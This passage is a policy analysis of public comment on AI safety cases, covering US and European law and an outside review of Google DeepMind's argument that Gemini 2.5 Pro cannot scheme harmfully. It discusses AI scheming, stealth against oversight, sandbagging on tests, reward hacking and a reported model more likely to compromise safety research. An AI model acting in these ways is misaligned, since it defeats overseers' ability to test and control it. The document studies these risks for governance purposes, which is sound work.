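The procedure gives no one else a role. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with redactions where necessary. The publication clause does not cover provisional orders, which would go to Congress within three days. An outside researcher might therefore not learn why the government considered a model dangerous until the final order, up to 45 days after the government first acted.

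| Decision or document | What the public could do | What the developer could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General rules | Comment on the proposal; petition for changes | The same |
| Transparency report | Read it at release; contact the developer | Redact it and decide whether to reply |
| Critical safety incident | Report it, with no guarantee of review | Must report it, and the Under Secretary must review the report |
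| Provisional emergency order | No formal role, and no right to see it | Usually respond before it takes effect; apply for a hearing |
| Final emergency order | Read it after the Secretary issues it | Challenge it in court; apply to have it lifted |
| Decision to lift an order | Read it afterwards | Apply, and get an answer within 14 days |

The last row matters because asking to have an order lifted would be very close to submitting a safety case for approval. The developer would have to show that it had met the order's criteria or that its model no longer presented an imminent catastrophic risk. If the company in the cyberattack example installed a new filter and claimed that the model could no longer help intruders, outside researchers might know how to get past the filter. They could write to the Secretary, but the bill would not give them the developer's argument or require the Secretary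 to wait for their views. They also could not easily use the courts to force the Secretary to issue an order in the first place, because judges generally leave decisions not to enforce a law to the agency.

If the Secretary had published "methods" for making these risk findings, the Secretary would have to apply them in a technical assessment before making a finding for a final order. But the bill doesn't expressly require the Secretary to issue those methods as regulations. By publishing them as guidance instead, the department could probably avoid notice and comment on the tests that decide whether a model is too dangerous to use.

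The emergency procedure would at least be more open than the process behind June's export controls on Anthropic. It would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If that was the reason for the controls, Commerce would have had to give Anthropic a hearing on request and publish a final order to extend the restriction beyond 45 days.

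The July version of the bill would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers about the disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The ban would probably cover a state law that made developers publish their safety cases and answer comments.

Trahan has since proposed to change this. Her outline, released on 19 November, would make federal law a minimum and let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) added ten days later that she had not released the full text.

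As of 1 December, the bill had not become law and its future form was uncertain. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without him because he has not agreed to her changes. Those changes would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help to build their successors. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November, which improves Trahan's prospects in the new Congress.

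### Anthropic's draft and other bills

Anthropic has proposed letting a judge decide whether to suspend a model, in a confidential draft bill that Politico published on 16 October 2026. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal district judge in Washington, D.C., for the suspension, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The draft's thresholds for casualties and damage match the FRONTIER Act's. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency or official could suspend a model.

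The Administrative Procedure Act does not govern courts, so the judge's decision would not go through notice and comment. The proceeding could still be more open than a decision inside Commerce. Court filings are normally public unless a judge seals them, and judges usually explain their rulings. Outside experts could ask to submit a brief as friends of the court, but the judge could refuse it, or accept it and never mention it. Much of the technical evidence about a dangerous model might also be under seal.

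The draft bill would also require developers to publish transparency reports for new models, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. The published accounts of the draft describe no duty to answer comments on those reports. Like the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the draft would override some state disclosure laws.

Critics mostly attacked other parts of the draft. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the journalist Shakeel Hashim considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act because, under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence and the government would find it much harder to block a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, agreed that it was weaker but called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading AI companies had done. Anthropic told lawmakers that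 it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". As of 20 October, the draft was still a proposal that Anthropic was circulating on Capitol Hill.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal took a different approach in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which they introduced in September 2025. Their bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid companies to deploy the most advanced systems unless they took part and supplied the information the department requested. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. As introduced, the bill does not require a finding that a system is safe before its release. A company could apparently get a bad test report and still release its model lawfully, and the public would have no proposed approval to comment on. The department would also have to recommend a permanent oversight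 system to Congress, which could then decide whether to include public comment. Congress had not enacted the bill by late 2026.

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after certain incidents. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. The department would have 90 days after enactment to write rules requiring companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. An ordinary 60-day comment period would take up two-thirds of that time, so the department might claim good cause to skip it.

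### Duties to consult in the EU and the UK

European law draws a similar line between general policy and individual decisions. The Treaty on European Union requires the European Commission to consult widely on the Union's actions. For a decision about one company, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives the person it would adversely affect a right to be heard. If the Commission's AI Office were about to restrict a model, the model's provider could therefore claim a hearing, but an outside researcher generally could not. As in the United States, laws on particular products can go further. Under the EU's rules on genetically modified food, the public has 30 days to comment on the food safety authority's opinion about a product.

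Britain has no general duty to consult the public either. A duty can come from a statute or from a public body's clear promise or settled practice. The British government had promised "the fullest public consultation" before changing its policy on new nuclear power stations, and in 2007 Greenpeace persuaded the High Court that the government's consultation was unlawful. When a public body consults, the courts expect it to do so before making up its mind, to provide enough information and time for a sensible response, and to consider the responses conscientiously. A British regulator that promised to take comments on AI safety cases might therefore have to keep its promise, whereas an American agency would normally have to put the promise into a regulation before commenters could rely on it in court.

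## Why might outside comment help, and which document should be opened?

The law mostly lets companies and regulators decide without public comment, so the argument for inviting it has to rest on what it would achieve. Dean Ball, then a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early proposal in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), although they disagreed about the Californian bill that Newsom vetoed that year. They wanted frontier companies to publish their safety cases, redacted where necessary. No regulator would have to approve them. Scientists and the public would evaluate them and perhaps offer feedback, but Ball and Kokotajlo did not ask companies to reply. In the same month, Buhl and colleagues urged developers to "produce and share" safety cases, which a company could do by showing them only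 to a regulator.

There are four main arguments for opening these documents to outsiders, and only some of them support a duty to answer.

### The authors' incentives

The people who write a safety case are looking for reasons to think the system is safe, and the company that pays them usually wants to release it. So they may stop looking for problems too early or interpret an ambiguous test result too favorably. Outsiders have less reason to approve the system, so they may notice problems the writers missed.

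Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of Anthropic's current safety policy, describes this pressure in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Under the previous policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down if it declared that a model had crossed certain capability thresholds. He recalls "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's systems lacked those capabilities. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but outsiders have little means of checking that.

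*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) gives a more serious example from nuclear power. It cites research that found Japan's nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, while critical safety problems persisted behind formal compliance. Both examples show that insiders can have reasons to miss a problem, but neither shows that public comment would have exposed it.

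Outsiders have motives too. A competitor may want to delay a release, and a researcher may want attention for a dramatic finding. Employees also know far more about the system. Ryan Greenblatt favours outside review, but in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* he says it is not obvious that outsiders without conflicts of interest would do much better than employees at companies with relatively strong safety teams. These are good objections to comments that depend on the commenter's judgement, but they matter less when anyone can check the point. For example, if a competitor notices that the testers gave the model only one try at each task, others can check that whatever the competitor's motives.

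This argument supports a duty to answer objections. A company with a reason to overlook a problem also has a reason to ignore the person who reports it, and publication alone doesn't remove that reason. The company's answer may be as biased as its safety case, but other people can compare it with the objection.

### Knowledge that no panel has

A general-purpose model can cause harm in many fields, and a company choosing a panel of reviewers has to guess which fields matter. An open invitation lets people come forward with relevant knowledge the company didn't anticipate. In the cyberattack case, a hospital's IT manager who has heard staff read their passwords over the phone might notice the missing phishing test sooner than a specialist in software flaws.

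Feakins and colleagues write that it is still unclear which hazards a developer should identify in a frontier system. Clymer and colleagues, for instance, limited their analysis to catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, which leaves out lesser harms such as the psychological effects of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Kierans and colleagues want a US government framework for managing AI risk to require "diverse expertise and stakeholder perspectives", though a well-chosen panel could supply some of that.

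Ball and Kokotajlo say that open-source software tends to become more secure because its code is public, and they compare this to publishing documents that describe how a model should behave. The comparison could also apply to safety cases if enough capable people read them.

That condition may not hold, because the IT manager has a full-time job and may never hear about the consultation. Buhl and colleagues expected that even developers and regulators would find it hard to build enough capacity to review safety cases. A company might do better to ask its panel which other experts to call. Calls reach people who don't read consultation notices, although someone on the panel would still have to think of hospitals.

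Publishing the document with an address for comments would bring most of this benefit, because a company that hadn't thought of phishing would usually want to know. Requiring the company to answer comments would help mainly by assuring busy specialists that somebody will read them.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Tests can help estimate a risk, but they can't establish how much of it people should accept. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that a training method could reduce the risk of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. More testing could make those figures more precise without showing that the remaining risk is worth taking. If people have a moral claim to be heard about dangers that others impose on them, the developer should not decide alone whether that risk is acceptable.

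Safety engineering recognises this claim only in part. Feakins and colleagues write that the affected parties, including regulators, users and developers, need to decide how much remaining risk to tolerate. In practice, a "risk owner" chooses whether to accept the risk or spend more on reducing it. British rules let the owner stop reducing it when the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. For a frontier model, the owner would presumably be the developer, which might accept more sycophancy as a side effect of training the model to refuse dangerous requests, without giving the affected users a say.

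Public comment is an imperfect remedy. Commenters are rarely a representative sample of the people at risk, and elected legislators have a better claim to speak for everyone else. It would also be odd to ask again for every model how much risk is tolerable. A general rule or a safety framework could settle that once, and the public could comment on the rule or framework. Anthropic's risk reports are a partial exception, because in them the company weighs the benefits of particular models against their risks.

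Publishing a decision doesn't satisfy people's claim to be heard, since they can read it without having any influence on it. The argument therefore supports a duty to answer comments, but mainly for whoever decides how much risk other people should accept. A company can explain its reasoning, but it was not elected to make that decision.

### A record to compare with later incidents

If a developer publishes its claims before a release, other people can compare them with what happens afterwards. This works only if the claims are specific enough to be proved wrong and any incidents become known.

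The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives the example of a team responding to a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) posted on social media. The team can consult the safety case from the model's release to help it decide whether the existing safeguards are sufficient. The safety case doesn't have to be public for the team to do this, but publishing it would let researchers, insurers and injured people make a similar assessment.

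According to Kierans and colleagues, secrecy about safety practices makes it hard to assign liability after harm. They also point out that American courts can find a company negligent even if it followed common practice. In a 1932 case, the owner of a tugboat without a working radio receiver breached its duty of care, although tugboats commonly went without one, because a receiver was cheap compared with the lost cargo. A published safety case might similarly show that a developer had considered and rejected a cheap precaution.

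The record can also affect decisions before anything goes wrong. Anthropic published a report on its safeguards in 2025. Karnofsky says that when colleagues later considered changing those safeguards, people often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update.

Companies might also disclose less if they could be quoted in court. A cautious lawyer might replace "the model solved 2 of 60 tasks" with "performance was limited". Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough documentation protects a responsible company. They cite research on nuclear security, involving judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that such documentation could significantly reduce an operator's liability and improve its access to insurance. But nuclear operators have special liability rules, so AI developers may not get the same benefit.

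Publication is enough for most of these comparisons. Written replies would add evidence of what the company knew. If an intruder later used the model for phishing, the company's reply to the earlier comment would show whether it took the warning seriously and why it went ahead.

### Greenblatt's argument for risk reports

These arguments apply to risk reports as well as safety cases, and Greenblatt thinks companies should concentrate on publishing risk reports. His proposed report would contain all the significant evidence about current and near-term catastrophic risk at a company. It would cover broken safety commitments, security failures, misbehaviour by models and interviews with employees about the risks. It would also identify dangers that the company lacks the evidence to rule out, but it wouldn't have to estimate the overall level of risk.

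Greenblatt's main objection to safety cases is that writing one puts researchers "in the frame of trying to argue why a model is safe". He expects the effect to be worse because a company would very likely go ahead even without a good case, leaving its staff under pressure to write something reassuring for a decision the company had already made. He also doubts that companies will write serious safety cases about the risks that worry him most. Since people disagree so much about those risks, he would rather give them the evidence than one company's conclusion. He concedes that a company could play down its problems in a risk report too.

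Karnofsky agrees that it is easier for a company to be honest in a risk report, which describes the level of risk "whatever it is", than in a document meant to show that the company has met a standard. His account of the old thresholds supports this. GovAI also reports Anthropic's argument that it had an incentive not to declare a threshold reached, because doing so would have burdensome consequences.

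But Karnofsky also found that writing Anthropic's report on its safeguards helped the company see its biggest weaknesses, even though the report, much like a safety case, explained why the company believed it met its own standard. This suggests that the consequences of failing distort people's judgement more than arguing for safety does. If so, judgement would be more distorted where a regulator could block a model, and outside criticism would be more valuable there. However, this is one employee's recollection, and Anthropic benefits from a policy that no longer commits it to pause.

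Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is really criticising bad safety cases, which result in what engineers call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves what a company has already decided. They argue that in a good safety case, developers collect evidence about risk throughout the system's development. That answers the complaint that safety cases neglect evidence, but it doesn't explain why a company that intends to go ahead anyway would write a good one.

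### Who should bear the burden of proof

Greenblatt himself raises the most important objection to his proposal, which is that a developer should have to show that its system is safe, and should stop if it can't. Evidence about these risks will probably be sparse, and the company can hide unwelcome findings or avoid looking for them. If the company must give the public a safety case, missing evidence means it has failed to show that its system is safe, which sounds like a reason to pause. If it must give only a risk report, the same gap can be read as "no compelling evidence for risks", which sounds like permission to continue.

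According to Karnofsky, Anthropic activated stricter protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from its models was low. The main concern was that they might help novices produce chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after work that included a randomised controlled trial, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Throughout that time, a safety case that relied on the model's inability to help would have failed, and a risk report would have contained no clear proof of danger.

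Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof and that people should object when developers can't meet it, but he doesn't think emphasising safety cases would enforce that burden. He expects companies to write bad safety cases and doubts that pointing out the flaws would persuade anyone to take strong action. He also thinks employees might become less likely to look for evidence of risk. He thinks developers should say openly when they can no longer argue convincingly for safety, and should perhaps include a safety case in the risk report for others to criticise.

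He adds that outsiders don't know enough about how a company trained its model to rule out that the model is deliberately doing badly on tests. It is therefore unclear whether any company could demonstrate safety today without giving outsiders much more access.

Critics of Anthropic's new policy are less willing to give up the promise to pause above a certain level of danger. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter wrote that many people had understood this promise as the main safety reason for such policies. On that view, a more candid report does little to make up for losing it.

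Much of this disagreement depends on whether anyone can stop the company from releasing a model. If a regulator can, the burden of proof has a practical effect, so it makes sense for the developer to submit a safety case and for the public to look for defeaters. A failed safety case changes little when the company will go ahead regardless, and the public then learns more from the evidence. Anthropic's policy makes a similar distinction. Karnofsky describes its recommendations for the whole industry as a regime inspired by the Food and Drug Administration, in which developers must make a case that risks are low, but the company itself mainly promises to publish risk reports and a roadmap of its safety goals. As long as American law requires no approval before release, Greenblatt's choice is more practical, particularly if the report includes a safety case.

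### What a commenter could say about each document

The invented cyberattack case shows how comments would differ from one document to another.

| Document | A useful comment | What a good answer would contain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety case | An attacker could make a thousand attempts, so a test with one try per task doesn't support the claim | New results, a narrower claim or a reason why more tries wouldn't matter |
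| Risk report | The report omits an incident in which a customer used the model to enter a company's network | Whether the incident changes the developer's view of the risk |
| Safety framework | The threshold for dangerous cyber skills ignores phishing | A revised threshold or a reason for the omission |
| Transparency report | The summary gives the score but not the number of tries | The missing number |
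| Regulator's safety determination | The regulator compared the model with a search engine, when it should have used the older models that attackers already have | Why the regulator chose that comparison |

A duty to answer significant objections would be easiest to apply to a safety case, because a safety case makes a central claim. An objection is significant if, were it correct, that claim would fail. A risk report may have no such claim. A developer could respond to a comment about an omitted incident by adding a paragraph and changing nothing else. A useful duty would also require the developer to say, with reasons, whether the new evidence changed its assessment of the risk or its decision to keep offering the model.

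## What did outsiders find when they reviewed a published AI safety case?

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published its argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months looking for flaws in it. Their April 2026 paper, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, is the best available evidence of what people can find in a safety case when they have little more than the public text. The reviewers found serious gaps in the reasoning, but could not tell how Google DeepMind used or supervised the model. There is no sign that the company changed anything in response.

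### The argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

The safety case assumes, as a worst case, that the model's aims differ from what its developers intended. Google DeepMind argued that such a model would need two abilities to cause severe harm. These are stealth, meaning that it can act without detection as well as the most skilled humans, and basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows and can use facts about itself and its surroundings. The company claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of them. If both claims are right, the model's aims could not lead it to cause severe harm, and nobody has to prove that those aims are good.

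The claim about stealth relies on a comparison with employees. Google DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill to succeed. To show that the model lacked this skill, Google DeepMind gave it five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

Google DeepMind had also listed several defeaters itself and open-sourced the tests. The reviewers praised it for being more explicit than most developers about how its argument worked. Commenters on a typical AI safety document would therefore have less to examine.

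### Six people, one day a week

The reviewers came from SaferAI, the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce and City St George's, University of London. Between them they knew system safety, machine learning, AI governance and model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. One of them, Robin Bloomfield, had helped develop Assurance 2.0, the review method they used. Each worked about one day a week for three months.

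The reviewers had little contact with the developer, Google DeepMind, which clarified what its main claim meant before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The paper includes no reply from the company, and no public reply seems to have appeared elsewhere.

Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts, so that they would not all follow the same line of thought. Some then checked the logic of each step, while others examined the tests and the cited research. The reviewers also made their own list of ways an AI inside the company could cause harm, and wrote three "counter-cases", which are structured arguments that the developer has not justified its conclusion.

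The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the authors' tendency to look for evidence that it was safe. This helps to find problems, but it doesn't produce a neutral verdict. They also judged the safety case by the standards for a document that supports a release decision, although they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it that way. The model card (a short technical report) for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the safety case, but the company may have meant it as exploratory research. If so, the complaints about missing engineering paperwork matter much less, but the errors in reasoning still matter.

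### A claim without clear limits

Google DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the safety case. In another paper, it had described severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold for society to decide. The reviewers answered that the company has to say what it means by the term until society agrees on a threshold. To continue their review, they defined severe harm as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The definition matters because a developer can much more easily argue that a model can't threaten humanity than that it can't cause a billion-dollar outage.

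The main claim was also broader than the argument for it. In its diagram, Google DeepMind claimed that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but in the text it mostly discussed harm through scheming. The reviewers understood that the company chose the broad wording deliberately, because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The claim therefore depends more heavily on the oversight, which the company described only in the abstract.

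Google DeepMind wrote that the safety case covered "internal deployment". The term could mean use by its own staff or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people use. The company also left unclear whether "the model" included the tools, memory and other software around it. The reviewers outlined their own version of a realistic system with eleven components and found that the tests examined only one, the language model itself. Other components could supply information that the model would otherwise have to work out. The developer in the invented cyberattack case partly avoided this problem by specifying which software its claim covered.

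Google DeepMind expected the argument to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, but it gave no measurable conditions under which the argument would lapse. The reviewers thought this was a fundamental weakness, because a company that wants more useful models will try to improve some of the abilities that, according to the safety case, the models lack. A new test result could therefore invalidate the argument well before the four months are over.

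### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

Google DeepMind had claimed that people under ordinary oversight "cannot cause severe harm", and had inferred that an AI would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers' simplest objection was that people under such oversight had already caused severe harm. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

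Nobody at either company needed to hide anything. Employees had access to a powerful system, and the usual checks failed.

Only CrowdStrike is a clear case of severe harm by the reviewers' definition, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half of their $1 billion threshold. Both incidents were accidents, and neither shows how often a company would miss deliberate sabotage. But one example is enough to refute a claim that something "cannot" happen, and a deliberate fault could look much like an accidental one. Google DeepMind could reply that its oversight is stricter than CrowdStrike's, but it would then have to describe that oversight.

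This objection required no special access and little technical knowledge. Anyone who remembered the CrowdStrike outage could have raised it in a public comment.

The reviewers also checked Google DeepMind's support for its two requirements. In the diagram, the company cited "threat modelling and examples" for the claim about human oversight, but the reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees. For situational awareness, the company cited two sources as evidence of expert consensus. One of them also describes failures that don't require situational awareness, such as reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored during training.

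### Eleven tests that amount to about three

Nine of the eleven situational-awareness tests were variations on one task, in which the model had to notice that it couldn't finish its work without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. A score of 2 out of 60 in the cyberattack case would likewise be less reassuring if 50 of the 60 tasks had involved the same kind of software flaw.

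The reviewers judged that two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported Google DeepMind's claim. A third was so complex that a model might fail it through poor planning rather than poor stealth. They counted the other two as weak evidence against the claim. In one of those, models swayed people's decisions between 35% and 56% of the time without being detected.

To judge the strength of the evidence, the reviewers compared how likely the results would be if a claim were true with how likely they would be if it were false. If the two likelihoods are about equal, the evidence hardly helps to decide whether the claim is true. The reviewers gave their answers in words because they considered numbers too subjective. They found moderate support for the claim that the model did badly on these particular tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack the abilities in real use.

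A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Google DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but did not rule it out. Sandbagging is a particular problem for tests designed to detect scheming, because a model capable of scheming would have a reason to fail them.

In their first counter-case, the reviewers argued that no set of behavioural tests could be enough. They wrote that engineers of systems that can cause severe harm typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion. Passing *n* independent tests without a failure gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*, so showing a rate of one in a billion would take about three billion tests. By that standard, almost any safety case for a current frontier model that relied on tests alone would fail. A developer could reasonably dispute the standard, and further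 comments would not settle the dispute unless somebody had the authority to set one.

The second counter-case concerns the assumption that people will supervise AI systems at least as well as they supervise employees. AI systems can produce more work than people can check, and supervisors get tired or come to trust the system too much. In the third, the reviewers argued that testing the product is not enough without evidence about the organisation, such as how it controls updates and who can veto a release. Feakins and colleagues make a similar point about aircraft engines, for which testing is only one step in the safety argument.

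The review's appendix on logical validity lists 20 defeaters, ten of which it says Google DeepMind had already noted. But Google DeepMind had not estimated how much risk these ten left or explained why that risk was acceptable. A duty to answer comments would have been useful even for defeaters the company already knew about, because it would have had to give its reasons.

### What the public text could not settle

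The reviewers could find reasoning errors in the published paper and its sources, but often could not tell whether the company had better evidence that it had not published.

| Subject | What the reviewers could establish from public material | What they would have needed from Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main claim | It leaves "severe harm" undefined and is broader than the argument | The threshold the company had in mind, and why |
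| Purpose | The published documents are ambiguous | Whether the safety case influenced a release decision |
| System and users | The tests cover only the language model | Which tools the model had, which teams used it and for what |
| Oversight | The paper assumes that it works, and CrowdStrike is a counter-example | Records of how well human reviewers and automated monitors performed |
| Tests | Nine of the eleven on situational awareness are nearly the same | Evidence that the model was not sandbagging |
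| Risk management | The paper contains no formal list of hazards and no target for reducing risk | Any such documents that existed inside the company |

The missing information also slowed the reviewers down, because they had to write their own description of the system and do their own hazard analysis. They write that with closer contact they could have rejected the safety case early, on grounds they had found almost at once, and asked for what was missing before doing more work. A one-page reply could have saved the team weeks, which is a practical reason for making developers answer comments. The reviewers recommend that developers who withhold evidence at least disclose that it exists and explain its role in the argument.

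Other AI safety documents have the same gaps. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) compares common types of safety claim with the material needed to check them. When a company reports that a red team found its model gave no dangerous help with weapons, for example, it almost never publishes the test procedure or the reasons for its threshold. The paper describes Anthropic's disclosures about Claude Mythos Preview as the most cooperative available, but outsiders still could not reproduce the results that mattered for safety.

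### First impressions and structured analysis

The reviewers kept their notes from the first reading and returned to them at the end, so their quick comments can be roughly compared with their slower analysis. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that many of the later findings were already visible in the combined notes. The reviewers could also tell from the start that the safety case was incomplete. Those with more experience of AI, model testing and safety assurance noticed more.

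The six weeks of structured analysis that followed even left out some good points from the first reading. One was that Google DeepMind called its reasoning an inability argument but relied on human oversight, which belongs to a control argument. Another was that the company treated scheming as something a model either can or can't do, although a model might be able to do it partially.

This is encouraging for public comment, which also involves combining separate readings. But the review was not a controlled experiment. The same people did both readings, and they had studied the review method the week before the first one. An open invitation would attract some readers with much less preparation, and nobody would assign them the tedious work of checking citations or comparing eleven tests. It might also attract specialists the team lacked.

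The team's own judgement is the main evidence that its findings were good. The paper appears on the website of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, so other researchers have probably looked at it, but nobody seems to have checked independently how many of the objections are correct. Without a reply from Google DeepMind, it is also hard to tell which objections the company could have answered easily. The team's four person-months of work produced one round of criticism of one document, which is relevant to whether there are enough reviewers.

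### Did public criticism lead to corrections elsewhere?

The clearest case of public readers prompting a correction came in April 2026, when Anthropic clarified its safety policy after people pointed out two unclear passages. There seems to be no confirmed case in 2025 or 2026 of a developer correcting the reasoning in a safety case, risk report or system card because of a critique based only on published material, though a few cases come close. (A system card is the long report that a developer publishes about a new model and its tests.)

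Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro almost a month after the public could use the model, and the first version did not mention outside testing. According to the campaign group PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information*, Google added a reference to "third party external testers" on 28 April 2025, without naming them. British lawmakers later accused the company of a breach of trust. In Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), a company spokesperson responded that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers check its models, "and Gemini 2.5 is no exception". Critics had drawn attention to the omission and may well have caused the edit, but the timeline alone doesn't prove it. The edit added a missing fact and did not change Google's view of the risk.

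Anthropic's changelogs show that early versions of its safety documents contain errors worth finding. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company clarified that its red team had tested only one key component of a monitoring system, not the full system. A commenter would have wanted to know that, because a successful test of one part is little evidence that the others work. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic changed a commitment about "all future models" above a certain capability to one about "all future frontier models", to match its earlier wording. It removed a misattributed quotation from the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview within a day. The changelogs don't identify who noticed these problems, so employees may have found them all.

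The closest match between criticism and correction involves the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had restricted the use of the models for developing rival frontier models, and two days after release it revised these safeguards and its description of them. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by researchers at the Norwegian research institute Simula, criticised a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. However, the analysis appeared after US export controls had led Anthropic to shut the models down, and therefore after the revision. Other readers may have complained sooner.

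The Simula researchers had only the documents, but they still found a mismatch between Anthropic's evidence and how the company presented it. Deep in the card, Anthropic reported a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. The researchers argued that a reassuring headline obscured this result. They found similar problems in an OpenAI document.

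Other critics also got no visible correction. A reader on the forum LessWrong pointed out in *Is Claude Mythos the most dishonest* that a chart in the Mythos Preview card gave the model a "dishonesty rate" of 80%, the highest of any model shown. The context suggested that the label should have been "honesty rate", and another chart appeared to have the same mistake. The reader had asked an older Claude model to look for errors in the charts, and it flagged this one first. It is unclear whether Anthropic fixed either chart. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argued that Anthropic had raised a danger threshold while calling the change a clarification. Anyone could check this by comparing the two wordings, but Anthropic had no duty to respond.

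Developers sometimes respond to criticism without correcting anything. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law GPT-5.3-Codex AI model watchdog claims* (2026) reports that OpenAI conceded the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but rejected the group's interpretation. OpenAI said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods. It had already given that explanation in the safety report it released with the model.

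Reviewers with inside access have a better record of changing documents. METR (2025) describes several revisions to an Anthropic risk report during its review. The most significant correction to a published risk assessment also depended on inside information. Anthropic had run 133 million chats with contractors while its filters against biological weapons were off, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. The company's February 2026 risk report did not cover the platforms the contractors used, and Anthropic later raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". A commenter could have asked in February whether the report covered contractors, but could not have known from the text that the filters were off.

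## Does broad scrutiny catch technical errors in software, science and AI benchmarks?

Broad scrutiny catches technical errors, but it can take years, and extra readers help less than expected because they tend to miss the same things. Developers have published too few safety cases for anyone to measure how well the public corrects them. There is more evidence from open-source software, scientific papers and the benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) that companies use to compare AI models.

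### "Many eyes" in open-source software

Anyone may read the code of open-source software. In 1999 the programmer Eric Raymond coined "Linus's law", according to eSecurity Planet's *With So Many Eyeballs, Is Open Source Security Better?* The law, named after Linux creator Linus Torvalds, holds that given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow, meaning somebody will find each one easy to spot. Ball and Kokotajlo had a similar idea in mind when they compared open code with published AI documents.

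Raymond was describing a large group of testers and programmers who use a program and report the problems they run into, until someone recognises the cause. This works well for errors that disrupt ordinary use. A security flaw may disrupt nothing until an attacker exploits it, so somebody has to look for it.

Heartbleed was a flaw of this kind in OpenSSL, a free package that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. One computer could send another a short message, state its length and ask for it back. OpenSSL didn't check that the stated length was correct. Someone who sent a single word and claimed it was 64,000 characters long would get back the word plus whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, possibly including passwords and encryption keys.

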